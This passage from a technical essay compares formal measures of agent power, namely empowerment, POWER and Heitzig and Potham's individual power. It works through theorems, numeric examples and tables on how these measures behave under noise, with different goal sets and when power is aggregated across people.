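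This objection applies to reading only the end state, not to channel capacity in general. A sensor that records the whole path distinguishes two paths in the first building and four in the second, so the scores become one bit and two bits. The thesis accepts that a trajectory-based version might fix the example, but prefers POWER because its definition already uses the value an agent can obtain.

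POWER has some of the same weaknesses as a count. If every state can be reached from every other, POWER is equal everywhere when γ = 1, just as empowerment becomes equal everywhere at a long horizon. POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, so the thesis adds a version that uses only policies the agent knows. In the thesis's lottery example, two of five final states are almost impossible to find. With uniform rewards, this version of POWER is 0.5 for an agent that acts at random, 0.75 for one that knows how to reach three of the states, and 0.833 for one that knows how to reach all five. A count could be corrected similarly, by including only the final states that the agent knows how to reach.

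### What empowerment guarantees for unknown rewards

Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt, whether or not there is noise. An agent has a set of skills, each leading to some distribution of end states. It then learns the reward of every state and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. If J is the reward it gets this way on average, and I is the mutual information between skills and end states in nats, then

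J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

The right side is about half of I, or 0.34 per bit. The rewards are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so an agent with no choice gets zero on average.

The first step of the proof compares one skill with the average of all skills. An agent that could choose only between these two would gain an amount proportional to the distance between their outcome distributions, and an agent with the full set of skills gains at least as much. The second step shows that mutual information can be large only if the skills' outcome distributions are, on average, far from the overall distribution.

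The variance of each reward equals the number of states, which keeps the result from depending on how finely the world is divided into states. If every state is split into two copies and each skill divides its visits equally between them, the distribution of a skill's expected reward stays the same. If each reward's variance were fixed instead, the split would halve the variance of that expected reward.

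The guarantee is weak when an agent has many reliable options. The values below are for an agent that can reach any of k states with certainty, in a world with only those k states.

| Options k | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.37 | 7.06 |

Without noise, an agent that can reach more options with certainty does better in this setting, because the rewards are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that the state with more empowerment will bring more reward, and under noise the ranking can reverse.

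The guarantee can disappear when rewards favour some states or combinations of states over others. Ji and colleagues show that the lower limit must then be multiplied by the square root of the smallest variance of the suitably scaled rewards in any direction, where a direction is a way of weighting the states against one another. If there is a direction in which the rewards do not vary, the guarantee is zero.

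They also show that the actual benefit can be zero, however large the empowerment. In their construction, an agent chooses among K doors, each leading to a different room. One reward distribution that fits their proof always gives all the rooms the same reward, so the agent's complete control over which room it enters makes no difference to the reward it gets.

Similar end states often have similar rewards, which weakens the guarantee less severely. On the open grid, suppose the reward changes by at most 0.01 from one cell to the next. The 61 cells within five moves are at most ten moves apart, so their rewards differ by at most 0.10. The rewards of just two cells 100 moves apart could differ by 1. In continuous worlds, Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable outcomes can fit into an arbitrarily small region, where a smooth reward is nearly constant. Empowerment can then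 grow without limit while the benefit of choosing among those outcomes shrinks towards zero.

### From attainable goals to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment with the ability to attain goals through a chain of inequalities. They consider a human who pursues one of N possible goals while an observer watches the trajectory:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

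*Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the human's goal and the trajectory, so it measures how much the observer learns about the goal. It cannot exceed the information that the human's actual behaviour sends into the trajectory, because the goal affects the world only through the human's actions. Empowerment is the maximum of that information over all possible behaviours, so goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment either.

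The lower bound on the left follows from how well an observer can guess the human's goal. If no trajectory satisfies more than one goal, the observer can guess whichever goal was satisfied. When humans usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the trajectory must reveal a lot about the goal. With two equally likely goals, each attained 90% of the time, the lower bound is 0.53 bits. With four equally likely goals that the human can always attain, it is two bits, which is also the most that anyone could learn about the goal.

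A human who can attain many different goals must have high empowerment, but a human with high empowerment may be unable to attain any of them. The board of useless toggles proves this. The human has more empowerment there than in the four rooms, but the trajectory reveals nothing about the goal and the human can attain none of the four goals, whereas in the rooms the human can attain all of them. The gap in empowerment widens with the horizon, and over six steps the board gives 18 bits and the rooms give 4.64.

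How much an outcome reveals about a human's goal is not a reliable measure of whether the human achieves it. Suppose there are two buttons, one for each outcome the human might want. Each button produces its outcome 90% of the time and the same failure otherwise. If someone secretly swaps the wires, the human will keep pressing the old buttons and never get the right outcome. But an observer who sees the outcomes still learns 0.9 bits about the goal, because the two goals still lead to different results. Empowerment does not change either, since someone who knew about the swap could use the buttons as well as before.

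The researchers also compared the measures in their 50,000 randomly generated states, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50 states. Every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits, and the floor 0.274 bits. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%.

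These disagreements come from noise. If every action had only one possible outcome, all three measures would rank states by the number of outcomes the human could reach. Consistent with this, the rankings agreed more closely when actions usually led to one particular outcome than when all their possible outcomes were equally likely. The simulations contained no useless toggles or swapped wires, either of which could have made agreement much worse.

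### Counting goals

The measure of attainment in this chain comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want an AI system to preserve and increase the power of the people around it without having to know their actual goals. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The person's capability C for a goal is the probability of reaching it when trying to, discounted by a factor γ for each step it takes. Individual power, in bits, is then

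I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals g. The exponent ζ is greater than one, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice.

In a deterministic world, this measure can become the same count. Let each goal be a single end state after exactly n steps, and suppose the person knows how to reach each one. Without discounting, C is 1 for every reachable end state and 0 for all others, so the sum is the number of reachable states and

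I(s) = log₂ |Rₙ(s)| = Eₙ(s)

Heitzig and Potham require γ to be below one, but with a fixed horizon of n steps this subtracts the same constant from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Each reachable state has a capability of γⁿ, so the score becomes log₂ |Rₙ(s)| + ζn log₂ γ. With γ = 0.99, ζ = 2 and n = 5, every score falls by 0.145 bits.

The measures give different values when outcomes are uncertain. The values below are in bits, for a single choice without discounting, where each goal is a single outcome.

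| Situation | Count of possible outcomes | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four certain outcomes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Eight equally likely outcomes, whatever the agent does | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| Two actions, each with a 10% chance of the other's outcome | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Stay, or jump to a random one of 100 cells | 6.64 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

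Heitzig and Potham prove that with ζ = 1, a perfectly rational person's individual power in this setting is never below their empowerment. With ζ = 2, the random jump adds almost no power, because it cannot reliably achieve any particular goal.

People who make mistakes can also lose power when they get more options. Suppose someone picks the option they want 20 times as often as any other single option. They succeed 83% of the time with five options, 53% with 19 and 25% with 61. For ζ = 2, their power is 1.80 bits with five options, 2.40 with 19 and 1.93 with 61. Their power peaks at 19 options, whereas a measure that counts options keeps rising.

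The choice of goals matters as much for individual power as the choice of sensor does for empowerment. If the goals divide the end states into non-overlapping groups, individual power in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of groups the person can reach, which equals empowerment measured with a coarser sensor that distinguishes only those groups. With the four rooms as goals, the useless toggles add nothing to individual power.

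In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) reject single end states as goals. They consider such goals too specific for complex worlds and note that using them causes problems when someone describes the world in more detail. For example, splitting one room into nine cells would turn one goal into nine.

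The opposite extreme, counting every possible set of end states as a goal, does not work either. A person who can reach k end states can attain any goal that contains at least one of them, which is a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of all goals. A person with one reachable end state can therefore attain half of all goals, and a person with five can attain 97%. Any further end states can together add less than 0.05 bits. A useful count of goals thus depends on someone selecting which goals are worth counting.

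How to add scores matters again when an AI system has to consider several people. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers, I, so that a loss for someone with little power weighs heavily. In the simplest case, the group's score is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), which in a deterministic world means adding up one divided by each person's count and taking the negative logarithm. Two people with 1 and 16 options have a group score of −0.09 bits, while two people with 5 options each have a group score of 1.32 bits. If two people have one bit of power each, taking away one person's bit lowers the group's score no matter how much power the other gains.

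### Ignorance and equal weights

The best argument for equal weights is that nobody knows what the agent will want. If there is no reason to expect a higher reward in one end state than in another, favouring either would be arbitrary. When rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, this argument fully justifies ranking states in a deterministic world by the number of end states reachable from them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly give all candidate goals the same probability to represent an observer's ignorance. Heitzig and Potham build equal treatment into their measure as an axiom called neutrality.

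Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals could defend giving equal weight to each cell or to each room. Suppose the agent can reach nine cells in a large room and one in a closet. Weighting cells equally gives the large room 90% of the total, while weighting rooms equally gives it 50%. Not knowing the goals also doesn't justify assuming that rewards in different cells are independent, which is unlikely if neighbouring cells have much in common.

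An AI system also rarely stays ignorant of a person's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely each goal is, and updating the weights as the system learns about the person. Suppose there are five possible goals. In state A the person can attain four of them, and in state B the fifth and one other. With equal weights, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4 before taking logarithms. If the system comes to believe there is a 70% chance that the person wants the fifth goal, and divides the remaining 30% equally among the other four, A's score falls to 0.3 and B's rises to 0.775.

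This fits the more modest claim that empowerment is a default for an agent without a better guide, not its final aim. Klyubin and colleagues put the qualification "all else being equal" in the title of their 2005 paper. Salge and colleagues later hypothesised that seeking empowerment produces behaviour that helps with many different goals. Ji and colleagues describe their theorems as a partial answer, in that the hypothesis holds for unknown rewards in worlds with separate states, but not in general.

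An agent that values options only as a means should sometimes choose a move that keeps fewer of them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, moving to the state with less POWER is best two-thirds of the time. An agent that knows its goal can often head for it directly, and it loses nothing by giving up other options on the way.
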